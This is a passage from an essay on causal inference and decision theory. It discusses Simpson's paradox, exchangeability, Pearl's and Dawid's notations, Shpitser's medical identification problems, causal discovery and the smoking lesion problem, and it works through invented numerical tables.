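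In their conclusion, they do call causality a useful guide to exchangeability, and the order of events a useful guide to causality. But they think causal claims reflect our judgement about the world. For example, people say that smoking causes lung cancer, but might one day say instead that a genetic factor causes both. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, still argued that inference rests on probability alone and that the probabilities are personal.

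### Pearl's objection

Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical notation for causal claims, agrees that no statistical criterion can tell an investigator which rows of the table to use, but he thinks Lindley and Novick misdescribed their discovery. He argues that if two causal stories can generate the same data and call for opposite decisions, the decision must depend on causal considerations. In his reading, exchangeability adds only terminology to their informal argument about causes and effects.

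His strongest objection is to the step where the doctor sets the probability that the patient is a man at 50% for either treatment. Lindley and Novick justify this by saying that the patient's unknown sex does not affect the decision. But the plant's unknown height does not affect the farmer's decision either. By the same reasoning, she would put the chance of a tall plant at 50% for both varieties, get 40% for white and 50% for black, and plant the wrong one. The step is sound for the patient because the decision does not affect the patient's sex, which is a different causal claim from the one Lindley and Novick wrote down.

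Pearl's notation distinguishes the two ideas, much like Sjölander's. In the table, P(man | C), the share of men among patients observed taking the drug, is 75%, but P(man | do(C)), the share of men if everyone is made to take it, is 50%. Pearl suspects that Lindley and Novick called causation ill-defined because in 1981 they knew of no notation for even the simple fact that a drug does not change a patient's sex.

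Pearl also argues that exchangeability depends on how the treatment comes about. Even if the treatment could be repeated and the next patient were drawn at random from the original 80, that patient might not be exchangeable with the group. If the original patients chose their own treatment and a doctor now imposes one, the overall rates may no longer apply, depending on what influenced the original choices. He concludes that once the agent has thought about those influences, she doesn't need a separate judgement of exchangeability.

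His criticism of the 50% step seems right, but this conclusion goes too far. A doctor seeing the patient from another city could understand perfectly how the disease produces positive test results and still not know whether it is as common in that city as among the original 100. She needs to judge how far the new patient resembles the old ones, as well as know what the treatment does. A causal account might include the differences between the cities, but somebody would first have to judge what they are. Pearl's objection does establish that the doctor and the farmer must say what their decisions affect to defend their different judgements. Lindley and Novick concede some of this when they remark that causality is a useful guide.

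### Features that the agent can observe

It may be possible to distinguish sex from height without mentioning causes. Christensen (2014), in *Comment*, a response to Armistead's paper on the paradox, holds that people can base a choice only on variables they have observed by the time they must choose. A doctor can usually observe a patient's sex before treatment, so she should use the rates for men or women. A farmer cannot observe the height of a plant she has not yet sown, so she should use the overall rates. The same goes for a third version of the table, in which normal and low blood pressure after treatment replace male and female.

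Christensen adds that a patient may get a second chance to choose. If she goes without the treatment and finds that her blood pressure is low, she might start taking it to try to bring her pressure back to normal. The farmer can't go back and change her seed. This is a sensible reminder that decisions happen over time, but the table contains no recovery rate for patients who switch.

In the original puzzle, the doctor does not know the patient's sex, so sex and height are both unobserved. Yet the doctor should weight men and women equally under both treatments, while the farmer should use different shares of tall plants for the two varieties. Observation alone therefore does not explain the difference. Christensen recommends weighting by the distribution of the unobserved feature given the act. Christensen also accepts Armistead's equal weights for the two sexes, remarking that they make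 sense if someone assigns the treatment at random. This justification again depends on how the treatment is assigned.

Christensen also questions the table itself, because the number of patients in each combination of sex and treatment is a multiple of ten, which suggests that the investigators chose these numbers in advance. If so, the 75% share of men among the treated comes from the study's design and does not describe a wider population. Likewise, if someone had picked fixed numbers of tall and short plants after they had grown, the farmer could not trust the overall rates. Lindley and Novick avoid this problem by treating the counts as frequencies in a large population. In practice, an agent needs to know how the investigators collected the data before she can take even the joint frequencies from a table.

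Pearl rejects some people's proposal to sort the cases by time instead, using the subgroups when the third feature comes before the treatment and the overall rates when it comes after. The subgroup comparisons may mislead an agent even when the feature comes first and she can observe it.

In an invented example, half of 640 patients live near a clinic and take a drug, while the other half live far away and do not. Half of each group carry a gene. Among carriers, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Among non-carriers, 10% recover with the drug and none without it. The drug therefore raises every patient's chance of recovery by ten percentage points. Before treatment, each patient takes a blood test for a harmless substance. The gene and the water near the clinic each make a high result more likely.

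| | High result | Of these, recovered | Low result | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, with the gene | 150 | 135 | 10 | 9 |
| Treated, without the gene | 90 | 9 | 70 | 7 |
| Untreated, with the gene | 70 | 56 | 90 | 72 |
| Untreated, without the gene | 10 | 0 | 150 | 0 |

If the records contain only treatment, test result and recovery, they match the original table with every count multiplied by eight, high results in place of men, and low results in place of women. Among patients with a high result, 60% of the treated and 70% of the untreated recovered. A patient who knows her result is high and goes by these rates refuses a drug that would help her.

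The rates mislead her because a high result can come from either the gene or the clinic's water. Patients who live far from the clinic don't drink its water, so 88% of those with a high result carry the gene, compared with only 63% near the clinic. Treated and untreated patients with the same result therefore differ in how often they carry the gene, although the two groups as a whole do not. Christensen's approach would still predict recovery well for a new patient if her treatment depended on where she lived, as it did for the others.

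### Dawid's regimes

In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Philip Dawid (2014) considers someone with a headache deciding whether to take aspirin. This person has records of whether other people took aspirin and how long their headaches lasted, but does not know why some of them took it. Even if he regards himself as exchangeable with the whole group, he may not be exchangeable with those who took aspirin, since they may have done so only for severe headaches. To use both groups' results, he must be able to regard himself as exchangeable with the takers and also with the non-takers, and the table does not show whether he can.

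Dawid expresses this with an indicator for the regime, the way in which acts come about. The indicator F has three values. F = 1 means that someone intervenes to impose aspirin, F = 0 means that someone intervenes to prevent it, and F = ∅ means that people act as they did when the data arose. F has no probability distribution. It simply labels which of three distributions a statement is about. There is no confounding when

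p(Y | X = x, F = x) = p(Y | X = x, F = ∅) for x = 0 and x = 1

The condition is that the outcome has the same distribution among people who did x of their own accord as it would have if someone imposed x. Dawid writes this as Y ⫫ F | X, which means that the outcome Y is independent of the regime F once the act X is known. In other words, the act screens off the outcome from the regime.

The condition can also include a known covariate Z, such as sex. It then requires the outcome to be independent of the regime given both the act and the covariate, or Y ⫫ F | (X, Z). When this holds, an agent who knows her own value of Z can use the rates in her subgroup. If she does not know it, she has to average the rates over the subgroups. She can take the weights from the whole population only if Z also has the same distribution in every regime, or Z ⫫ F.

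The three versions of the table satisfy different conditions if sex is the only confounder among the patients and nothing confounds the choice of variety among the plants.

| Third feature Z | Y ⫫ F given X | Y ⫫ F given X and Z | Z ⫫ F | Rates if Z is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | No | Yes | Yes | 40% treated, 50% untreated |
| Height | Yes | Yes | No | 50% white, 40% black |
| Blood test | Yes | No | Yes | 50% treated, 40% untreated |

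For the plants, the rates within each height are good predictions, but averaging them with equal weights is a mistake because the share of tall plants changes when a farmer sows only one variety. For the blood test, the share of high results stays at 50% whoever takes the drug, but the rates within each result change when the way people come to take the drug changes. An agent who checked only the rates or only the shares could therefore choose wrongly in one of the two cases.

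Dawid's approach is close to Lindley and Novick's, since it uses only probabilities and judgements of similarity. It also makes the distinction Pearl found missing, between an act that someone imposes and one that people choose for themselves. Dawid describes the condition as a causal property converted into a probabilistic one. He prefers it to models that assign each person an unobservable variable and require that variable to be independent of the treatment, because he finds it perplexing to judge whether this independence holds.

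The notation states the condition, but someone must still judge whether it holds. Records of what people did of their own accord provide only the right-hand side of the equation, and the left-hand side concerns interventions that may never have taken place. Dawid says that randomising the treatment is the easiest way to make the two sides equal, and that without it one can only occasionally argue that the data are as good as randomised. A doctor who learns that a colleague kept the treatment mainly for men has good reason to reject the condition for the overall rates. If she knows nothing about how her colleague decided, she cannot tell from the 80 patients' records whether it holds.

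## What must be added to the frequencies

A doctor who knows how her colleagues chose which patients to treat can often correct for that selection. Ilya Shpitser, a specialist in causal inference, used this point to challenge evidential decision theory in a series of online debates. His example was HAART, a combination of drugs against HIV. Patients who get HAART die more often than patients who don't, because doctors give it to people who are already very sick. Anyone who compared only the two death rates would withhold a treatment that saves lives. Shpitser thought this was a more serious problem for the theory than Newcomb's demon, because doctors really do have to make decisions from records like these.

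He set four medical problems and asked evidential decision theorists for a method that solves all of them without using causal terms. To keep the problems simple, he assumed that the records are large enough to rule out chance variation and that each new patient comes from the same population as the old ones. He also assumed that the doctor knows the correct causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each factor to every factor it directly influences. In each problem, she can combine the graph with the recorded frequencies to work out a unique value for the treatment's effect, which statisticians call identifying the effect.

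### Four medical problems

In the first problem, a coin decided which patients got the drug. The doctor should give it to a new patient exactly when

P(death | drug) < P(death | no drug)

This is the simplest rule again, and here it is correct. The causal assumption is that the drug may influence death and that nothing influences both who takes the drug and who dies. This is easy to defend because the coin is connected with health only through the drug.

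In the second problem, doctors decided whom to treat by looking at the patients' vital signs, v, and recorded what they saw. The new patient's vital signs are unknown. The doctor should give the drug exactly when

Σᵥ P(death | drug, v) × P(v) < Σᵥ P(death | no drug, v) × P(v)

This is adjustment, which assumes that only the vital signs influence both treatment and death. Shpitser points out that the problem has the same structure as Sjölander's example of smoking and the genetic lesion.

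Suppose that the vital signs of 1,000 patients show that 600 are sick and 400 are well. The doctors gave the drug to 90% of the sick and 10% of the well. Among the sick, 40% of treated patients died, compared with 60% of untreated ones. Among the well, the rates were 5% and 10%. (These figures, like the others in the four problems, are invented.) Overall, 37.6% of treated patients died, compared with 17.1% of untreated ones. After adjustment for vital signs, the rates are 26% with the drug and 40% without it, so the doctor should prescribe it. If her colleagues had also considered how frail each patient looked and not recorded it, the formula could have misled her.

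The third problem has two doses. A coin decided who got an early dose. Doctors then recorded everyone's vital signs and used them, along with the record of the early dose, to decide who got a late dose. The new patient's doctor has to choose a whole course of treatment in advance. She should pick the early choice a₀ and the late choice a₁ that minimise

Σᵥ P(death | a₀, v, a₁) × P(v | a₀)

This formula differs from the second only in its weights, which now depend on the early dose. To see why this matters, suppose the 1,000 patients above got no early dose and another 1,000 did. The early dose cuts the share of sick patients from 60% to 20%. The doctors still give the late dose to 90% of the sick and 10% of the well, and it lowers the death rates by the same amounts as before.

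| Early dose | Late dose | Patients | Of these, sick | Of these, died | Death rate by the correct formula | Death rate with overall sickness as the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 260 | 180 | 76 (29.2%) | 12% | 19% |
| Yes | No | 740 | 20 | 84 (11.4%) | 20% | 30% |
| No | Yes | 580 | 540 | 218 (37.6%) | 26% | 19% |
| No | No | 420 | 60 | 72 (17.1%) | 40% | 30% |

Going by the raw death rates, the doctor would give only the early dose. By the correct formula, she gives both:

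Both doses: 20% × 40% + 80% × 5% = 12%

Early dose only: 20% × 60% + 80% × 10% = 20%

A doctor who had learned from the second problem to always adjust for vital signs might use the overall sickness rate of 40%. She would then expect 19% of patients to die with the late dose and 30% without it, whether or not they had the early dose. The early dose would look useless, so she would skip it if it had any side effects, even though it more than halves the death rate among patients who also get the late dose. Sickness is a confounder for the late dose, like sex in Lindley and Novick's table, but it is also partly a result of the early dose, like the height of the plants.

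The formula depends on two causal assumptions: only the coin influenced the early dose, and only the early dose and the recorded vital signs influenced the late dose. Shpitser allows for an unrecorded factor, such as general frailty, that makes patients both sicker and more likely to die. Comparing sick patients who had the early dose with sick patients who did not would then be a mistaken way to measure its benefit, since people who fall sick despite the early dose are probably frailer. The formula avoids this mistake because it compares courses of treatment only after averaging over sick and well patients.

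In the fourth problem, nobody recorded the confounder. Shpitser's hypothetical treatment is eating faeces, which protects people from stomach cancer by giving them useful gut bacteria. People who do this of their own accord may differ from others in unknown ways that affect their risk. However, the records do show who has the bacteria. Let a be the choice whether to treat, let m be the presence or absence of the bacteria, and let t run over treated and untreated people in the records. The risk of cancer under choice a is then

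Σₘ P(m | a) × Σₜ P(cancer | m, t) × P(t)

Here are some figures for 1,000 people.

| | With bacteria | Of these, cancer | Without bacteria | Of these, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (200) | 160 | 32 (20%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Untreated (800) | 80 | 4 (5%) | 720 | 108 (15%) |

Overall, 22% of treated people got cancer, compared with 14% of the others. The formula breaks the effect into two steps. Treatment raises the share of people with the bacteria from 10% to 80%, and no adjustment is necessary there because the unknown factor does not influence the bacteria except through the treatment. The second step is from the bacteria to cancer. Since the unknown factor can be linked to the bacteria only through treatment, comparing people with the same treatment removes the confounding. Averaged over the treated fifth and the untreated four-fifths, the cancer rate is 8% with the bacteria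 and 18% without them. Putting the steps together gives

Treated: 80% × 8% + 20% × 18% = 10%

Untreated: 10% × 8% + 90% × 18% = 17%

So treatment cuts the risk by seven points, even though nobody knows what the confounder was. The formula also assumes that the treatment affects cancer only through the bacteria. If instead there were no confounder and the treatment itself raised everyone's risk by 15 points, perhaps through infections, the table would be the same. The crude rates of 22% and 14% would then be right, and the doctor should advise against the treatment.

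### A probability distribution for the agent's own situation

Defenders of evidential decision theory replied that Shpitser had attacked a rule they do not hold. Like Ahmed, they distinguished the agent's own probability of death given "I treat the patient" from the death rate in the records. In their view, an agent needs only a probability distribution over her own situation, and she can reach it by any reasoning, including reasoning about causes. One defender added that causal decision theorists have no monopoly on the mathematics involved.

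They also showed how an evidential agent could handle the third problem by starting with the last decision. By then the doctor will have seen the vital signs. The late dose lowers the death rate from 60% to 40% among the sick and from 10% to 5% among the well, so she will give it in either case. Given that, she expects a death rate of 12% if she gives the early dose and 26% if she does not, so she gives both doses.

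The answer is right, but the doctor can treat 40% and 60% as her own probabilities for a sick patient only because she knows that her colleagues based their choices solely on the vital signs. The defenders justified this step by saying that the late dose and death have no common cause once the vital signs are known. Shpitser objected that "common cause" is a causal term, which appears in no textbook definition of evidential decision theory. He argued that if "I treat the patient" follows the same rules as Pearl's do operator, his opponents are causal decision theorists with a different notation, and if it does not, they will get some medical problems wrong.

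This part of the dispute is mostly about terminology. An evidential agent can use causal knowledge to form her probabilities and still disagree with a causal agent about Newcomb's problem.

Shpitser's other objection, which is much harder to answer, is that the observed frequencies don't contain enough information to determine the agent's distribution. He borrows an analogy from Pearl. A programmer with a complete description of how light reflects off a cup can draw the cup from any angle, but she can't tell what it will look like after someone smashes it. Similarly, a complete table of what happened to patients under their doctors' usual habits does not show what would happen if those habits changed.

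One defender's proposal was to spread the agent's confidence over all the causal graphs G that might be true:

P(outcome | act, data) = Σ over G of P(G | data) × P(outcome | act, data, G)

This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about causes, but it requires information beyond the frequencies. Suppose the agent in the cancer example considers only the two explanations above, an unknown confounder or a directly harmful treatment. Let q be her probability for the confounder, and suppose that her own choice would be no evidence about it. Her risk is 10q + 22(1 − q) per cent with the treatment and 17q + 14(1 − q) per cent without it, so she should take the treatment if q is above 8/15, or about 53%. Both explanations predict the same frequencies in the table, so adding more people to the records would not change q.

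So Shpitser's challenge does not refute the evidential theory as a rule of choice, but the theory's defenders have not shown how to derive the probabilities it requires from frequencies alone. Only information outside the table, such as knowledge of how infections cause cancer or records of further variables, can change q.

### Patterns of independence

The best hope of solving the problem from frequencies is to include more variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* notes that a causal model entails which variables depend on which others, and that people can also reason in the opposite direction, from observed correlations to causal structure. This reasoning requires at least three variables. If the records show only that heavier people have more hypertension, it could be because weight raises blood pressure or because high blood pressure leads to weight gain.

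Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, adds anxiety to this example. Suppose anxiety and weight are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with hypertension. If hypertension caused anxiety, then whatever linked weight to hypertension would also make weight correlated with anxiety. The same argument shows that hypertension does not cause weight gain. The remaining possibility is that anxiety and weight both cause hypertension.

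The conclusion depends on assumptions, two of which are general principles. Under the Markov condition, a variable is independent of every other variable except its own effects once its direct causes are known. So if two variables are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. Under the faithfulness condition, the only independencies are those that follow from the Markov condition. An analyst needs faithfulness to conclude, from the lack of a correlation between anxiety and weight, that neither causes the other. She must also assume causal sufficiency, which means that she has not left out any common cause of the variables she is studying.

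If variable B is directly linked to variables A and C, which are not directly linked to each other, the possible patterns are as follows.

| Causal structure | A and C overall | A and C among cases with the same B |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | Correlated | Independent |
| A ← B ← C | Correlated | Independent |
| A ← B → C | Correlated | Independent |
| A → B ← C | Independent | Correlated |

The last structure, which statisticians call a collider, is the only one that produces a distinctive pattern in the frequencies. Suppose hypertension affects 10 of 100 calm, light people, 40 of 100 anxious, light people, 40 of 100 calm, heavy people, and 70 of 100 anxious, heavy people. Across all 400 people, half of the anxious and half of the calm are heavy. But among those with hypertension, 64% of the anxious are heavy, compared with 80% of the calm. A calm person's hypertension isn't caused by anxiety,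 so it is more likely to be caused by her weight.

An agent who wants to avoid hypertension can use this result. In these figures, 55% of heavy people and 25% of light people have hypertension. Given the assumptions, the 30-point gap is the effect of weight, since weight causes hypertension and nothing confounds the comparison. Without the figures for anxiety, she could not have ruled out that hypertension influenced weight instead.

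A discussion of *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* suggests that this method can determine the direction of an arrow from only two structures, colliders and instrumental variables. An instrumental variable helps when the analyst already knows one arrow. Suppose a lottery gives some people free gym membership, and the analyst wants to know whether exercise improves sleep or good sleepers exercise more. If the winners go on to sleep better, exercise probably improves sleep. If sleep affected exercise and not the reverse, winning the lottery would make no difference to sleep. Larger networks mainly provide more chances to find one of these structures.

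### The doctor and the farmer with a fourth variable

Lindley and Novick's table has no such pattern, because every pair of its three features is correlated, both overall and when the third is held fixed. The frequencies therefore fit any causal order of treatment, sex and recovery, or of variety, height and yield.

But data on a fourth variable can distinguish the two cases. Suppose the treatment is plentiful for half of the patients and scarce for the rest, and white seed is likewise plentiful or scarce for the farmers. When the treatment is plentiful, 90% of men and 40% of women get it. When it is scarce, 60% of men and 10% of women do. Overall, 75% of men and 25% of women still get the treatment, so the original table is unchanged. Of the plants sown, 65% are white when white seed is plentiful and 35% when it is scarce.

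| | Supply plentiful | Supply scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 65% | 35% |
| Patients who are men | 50% | 50% |
| Patients who recovered | 43.5% | 46.5% |
| Plants of the white variety | 65% | 35% |
| Plants that grew tall | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Plants with a high yield | 46.5% | 43.5% |

The supply of white seed is correlated with height, as one would expect if variety influences height. The supply of the drug is not correlated with sex, so the drug does not influence sex. That was already obvious, but the same reasoning would work for a feature whose place in the causal order was unknown. The table also gives the size of the treatment's effect on recovery. When supply is plentiful, 30 more patients in every 100 get the treatment and three fewer recover, so the treatment prevents one recovery for every ten patients who take it. This matches the ten-point loss the doctor found by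 adjusting for sex. For the farmer, the same calculation gives a gain of ten points from the white variety.

This partly answers the argument from identical tables. Two cases with the same frequencies for three variables can differ when a fourth is included, so an agent with more frequencies may be able to tell which case she is in. But the calculation works only if supply affects recovery solely through the treatment and shares no common cause with recovery. If the drug tends to run short in summer, when patients recover more easily regardless of treatment, the three-point difference may be due to the season. An analyst could add the season to her records, but she would still have to judge whether anything else was missing.

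### Papineau on probabilities and causes

The philosopher David Papineau has defended inference from correlations to causes for forty years, while changing his mind about why it works. Papineau (1985), in *Probabilities and Causes*, treats correlations as evidence for causes. He illustrates this by supposing that smoking causes cancer only in people with some further condition X, and that other combinations of factors, Y, also cause it. Then

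cancer occurs exactly when (smoking and X) or Y

If smoking has no connection with X or Y, cancer will be more common among smokers, and the correlation is a sign of this underlying structure. His later paper shows what the difference in rates measures:

P(cancer | smoking) − P(cancer | no smoking) = P(X) − P(X and Y)

The right-hand side is the probability that X holds and Y does not, in which case a person gets cancer if she smokes but not otherwise. If X holds for 20% of people and Y, independently, for 5%, then 24% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer. The difference, 19%, is the share of people who would get cancer if they smoked but not otherwise. An agent doesn't know whether she is one of them, but Papineau thinks she should act on the probability that she is. The calculation assumes that smoking never prevents cancer. For a drug that cures some patients and harms others, the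 difference in rates would be the share it helps minus the share it harms.

If smoking is correlated with other causes of cancer, the agent has to adjust for them. Papineau stresses that the agent can ignore any cause that is not correlated with smoking. Unknown differences in metabolism may greatly change someone's risk, but they do not distort the comparison if smokers and non-smokers have them equally often. This makes the task much easier, because nobody could list every cause of cancer.

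In work from 1992 and 2001, Papineau went further, holding that causal order is nothing more than the pattern of correlations in a rich enough set of variables. He now gives an explicit definition along these lines, adapted from Daniel Hausman. A causes B if and only if A is correlated with B, everything correlated with A is also correlated with B, and something correlated with B is not correlated with A. In the hypertension example, anything correlated with weight would also be correlated with hypertension, while anxiety is correlated with hypertension but not with weight, so by this definition weight causes hypertension. If the definition were correct, a complete set of frequencies would contain all the causal facts, and Shpitser's cup would be a bad analogy.

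But Papineau has since abandoned this view, because a cause can be uncorrelated with its effect. In an example he takes from Germund Hesslow, birth control pills cause thrombosis directly, but also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. Suppose the pills directly cause four extra cases per 1,000 women. Pregnancy causes ten extra cases per 1,000 pregnant women, and the pills lower the share of women who become pregnant from 45% to 5%, which prevents four cases per 1,000 women. The two effects cancel out, so thrombosis is equally common with and without the pills. An analyst who relied on faithfulness would conclude that the pills do not affect thrombosis. Since the pills and thrombosis are both correlated with pregnancy but not with each other, she would also conclude that thrombosis causes pregnancy.

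The frequencies give the right total effect here, which is zero for women in general. They would still badly mislead a woman who could not become pregnant anyway, because the pills would raise her risk by the full four cases per 1,000.

On Papineau's current view, causes consist in laws that relate each variable to its causes and to a "noise" term, which stands for everything else that affects it. The noise terms must be independent of one another. Papineau (2022), in *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, explains how this gives the laws a direction. Suppose that parents' income P affects how much they spend on schools S, according to

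S = aP + e

where the noise e is independent of P. Algebra allows us to rewrite this as P = S/a − e/a, as if spending determined income. But e is one of the things that make up S, so the noise in the new equation is generally not independent of S. Only the first version has the right form for a causal law.

Correlations are again treated as evidence of something deeper, as they were in 1985, and the evidence is usually good. The Markov condition follows from the independence of the noise terms. Faithfulness is only a rule of thumb, but it is reliable because two effects are unlikely to cancel out exactly. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, is less optimistic about reducing causation to anything else, and finds that none of the main attempts provides a complete analysis. An agent can still use correlations as evidence about causes even if causation is irreducible.

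### What remains undetermined

Some causal structures have the same pattern of independence, as the first three rows of the table of patterns show. In one of Papineau's examples, pupils at private schools get better exam results, but the correlation disappears among families with the same income. Income may affect both schooling and results, in which case paying for a private school would not improve a child's results. The correlations would be the same if schooling affected income and income affected results, or if results affected income and income affected schooling. Researchers would normally reject those two possibilities because of the order of events, which they can't learn from the correlations.

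Papineau replies that further correlations could always decide between the causal structures. If one extra variable were correlated only with the choice of school, and another only with exam results, the only structure left would be the one in which income affects both. He cites a theorem that some possible set of further variables will always settle the causal order. He accepts that the world may not contain those variables. Even if it does, they may be unrecorded. He also notes that noise does not always reveal causal direction. If income and school spending jointly follow a normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve), an equation in either direction has noise that is independent of the variable on its right-hand side, so again only further variables can help.

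Hidden common causes are the greatest difficulty for a decision-maker. In the hypertension example, Papineau imagines that social class causes both anxiety and hypertension, and that anxiety has no effect on blood pressure. Anxiety would still be correlated with hypertension and uncorrelated with weight, so an analyst who had not recorded class would draw the same graph as before. If a patient took up meditation because of that graph, it would not lower her blood pressure. Papineau reports that researchers disagree about how far careful selection of variables can solve this problem. Epidemiologists and social scientists tend to think it often can, enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials, and econometricians are somewhere in between.

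Correlations can also arise without any causal link. Papineau repeats Elliott Sober's example of sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain, which are correlated because both have risen over the past two centuries. The way data are collected can also produce a correlation. A clinic that treats only people with hypertension would find that its anxious patients were less often heavy, as in the figures above, though neither condition affects the other in the population. To rule this out, an analyst has to know how the sample was collected, which may not be clear from the data.

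With limited data, the analyst may not even know which variables are independent. Exact cancellation is rare, but Papineau regards near-cancellation as a practical worry. If the pills in Hesslow's example raised the rate of thrombosis from 10 to 11 per 1,000, a study with 5,000 women in each group would probably miss the difference. The analyst would then treat the pills and thrombosis as independent, and might draw several other causal arrows in the wrong direction as a result.

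Causal discovery replaces the specific assumptions in Shpitser's four problems with more general ones. The doctor in the second problem had to know what her colleagues looked at before they prescribed the drug. An analyst who uses patterns of independence can do without some of that knowledge, but she has to assume that effects do not cancel out and, in the simple version of the method, that no common cause is missing. The first assumption is usually reasonable, but the second is about as hard to defend as the doctor's, because both require knowing that nothing important went unrecorded. Without an assumption of this kind, the frequencies may still limit the effect to a range.

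## Whether a deciding agent is typical of those who act

Some defenders of evidential decision theory think that an agent can find a reference class in which hidden common causes do not distort the comparison. On their view, a correlation misleads her only when she takes it from people who acted for reasons she does not share.

### The smoking lesion

Philosophers usually test this view on the smoking lesion problem, and Sjölander uses a version of it as a running example. Some people are born with a lesion that makes both smoking and cancer more likely, but smoking itself is harmless. The agent would enjoy smoking but cares much more about avoiding cancer, and she does not know whether she has the lesion.

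Suppose that 43.6% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 8.1% of non-smokers. If the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and having the lesion is worth −10, then under the simplest rule smoking scores 1 − 4.36 = −3.36 and abstaining scores −0.81, so the agent abstains. She gives up a pleasure without changing her risk of cancer. Under causal decision theory, she should smoke.

*Egan and Agents* discusses a similar case from the philosopher Huw Price. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Doctors discover that the bodily changes that lead to a migraine first make people eat chocolate, and that the chocolate does not cause the migraine. The paper takes it as clear that an intelligent person with no training in decision theory would tell Coco to keep eating chocolate. It also considers the verdict on such medical cases more certain than any verdict on Newcomb's problem.

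### The argument from selection bias

In the online debates where Shpitser presented his HAART problem, one participant argued that abstaining from smoking results from a mistake in statistics, for which evidential decision theory is not to blame. The argument has five steps:

1. An agent who takes the lesion rate among smokers as her own probability, given that she smokes, treats herself as a random draw from all smokers.
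2. She is not a random draw, because she would be smoking as the result of her present deliberation, and most smokers started for other reasons.
3. The right reference class is agents who are sufficiently similar to her and who acted in sufficiently similar circumstances.
4. Within that class, smokers have the lesion no more often than non-smokers.
5. An evidential agent who uses the right class therefore has no reason to abstain.

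The argument is easiest to accept for silly plans. People who throw away expensive things tend to be rich, but nobody should throw away a good coat in the hope of turning out to be rich. Someone who did would be acting on that hope, not because she could afford another coat.

The participant was unsure exactly which class was right and later retracted the argument, although at least one other participant still agreed with it.

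The first two steps are sound. They apply Dawid's point that the man with a headache may not be exchangeable with the people who took aspirin. But the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. In the blood-test example, comparing only patients with the same result was misleading, while the overall rates were right. A defender of the fourth step has to say which similarities matter and why they remove the correlation.

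### The tickle defence

One answer, the tickle defence, is that the lesion can make someone smoke only by making her want to. An agent can notice this desire, the "tickle", before she decides. Once she has noticed it, she would learn nothing more about the lesion from smoking, because the desire screens off the lesion from the act.

Suppose 40% of people feel the desire to smoke. Of these, 90% smoke and 50% have the lesion. Of the rest, 10% smoke and 5% have the lesion. The counts for 10,000 people are as follows.

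| | Smokers | Of these, with the lesion | Non-smokers | Of these, with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the desire (4,000) | 3,600 | 1,800 (50%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Do not feel it (6,000) | 600 | 30 (5%) | 5,400 | 270 (5%) |
| Everyone (10,000) | 4,200 | 1,830 (43.6%) | 5,800 | 470 (8.1%) |

The bottom row repeats the earlier rates. They differ only because 86% of smokers feel the desire, compared with 7% of non-smokers. An agent who knows she feels the desire puts her probability of having the lesion at 50% whether she smokes or not. Smoking then scores 1 − 5 = −4 and abstaining scores −5, so she smokes.

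Her probability of having the lesion rises from 23% to 50% when she notices the desire, and abstaining can't lower it again. She has followed evidential decision theory and also done what a causal theorist would advise.

The philosopher Ellery Eells extended the defence to hidden causes that produce no noticeable craving. A rational agent's acts depend on her beliefs and desires, so a hidden cause would have to affect her acts through these. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes his condition that the agent "monitors" her own deliberation, for example by knowing what she believes and desires. Eells claimed that following evidential decision theory will then lead her to the correct act. In one version of his argument, she first works out the value of each act and leans tentatively towards one of them. She can then treat this leaning, or "metatickle", as another fact about herself and calculate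 again. The act gives her no further evidence about the lesion if the leaning already provides all of it.

### Agents who are unsure of their motives

The tickle defence requires more self-knowledge than it may seem to. Suppose the agent would enjoy a cigarette in any case, perhaps for the company, and is only 90% sure that she also has the particular desire that goes with the lesion. She takes her other probabilities from the table.

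Only one in ten people with the desire abstains, so abstaining would be strong evidence that she lacks it. If she abstained, her confidence that she has the desire would fall from 90% to 50%, and her probability of having the lesion would be 27.5%. If she smoked, her confidence would rise to 98.8% and the probability of the lesion would be 49.5%. This difference of 22 percentage points lowers her expected utility by 2.2, which is more than smoking is worth to her, so she abstains. She would smoke only if she were at least about 97% sure either that she had the desire or that she lacked it.

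Eells can reply that his argument is about fully rational agents, who know their own motives. This would protect the theory, but an actual smoker needs advice that works when she is 90% sure of hers. It is strange that she should give up smoking because of this slight uncertainty, when she either already has the lesion or doesn't.

Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972 soon after he learned of Newcomb's problem, described a smoker to whom the tickle defence does not apply. The man thinks two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer equally likely. Either smoking sometimes causes cancer, or a genetic disposition to cancer tends to go with a nervous disposition that inclines people to smoke. If the second explanation is true, he has no independent way to find out whether he has that nervous disposition. Stalnaker therefore proposed a different rule:

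u(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(S)

Suppose that half of all people smoke, that 20% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer, and that a man is deciding whether to smoke. If smoking causes the cancer, those figures are his risks. If genes cause both smoking and cancer, his risk is the population average of 15% whether or not he smokes. If he gives the two explanations equal probability, he should expect a risk of 17.5% if he smokes and 12.5% if he doesn't. Half of the ten-point gap between smokers and non-smokers then counts against smoking, and he can disregard the other half without knowing anything more about himself. But he needs probabilities for the two explanations, which he can't get from the cancer rates.

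Authors also differ about what the agent in the smoking lesion case can know. In the online discussion of *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT*, someone asks whether people could check whether they enjoy smoking. The reply is that they can in some versions but not in others, and that there seems to be no agreed scenario. Some disputes about the verdict may come from these differences between versions.

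### Records of people like the agent

An agent who knows her motives may still find no records of people who shared them. A survey might record who smokes and who has the lesion, but would be less likely to record who felt a particular desire before deciding. She would then have only the bottom row of the table.

In the smoking lesion case, the agent needs to know only that the lesion rate among people with her desire is the same for smokers and non-smokers, not that it is 50%. If the rate is r, smoking scores 1 − 10r and abstaining scores −10r, so she smokes whatever r is.

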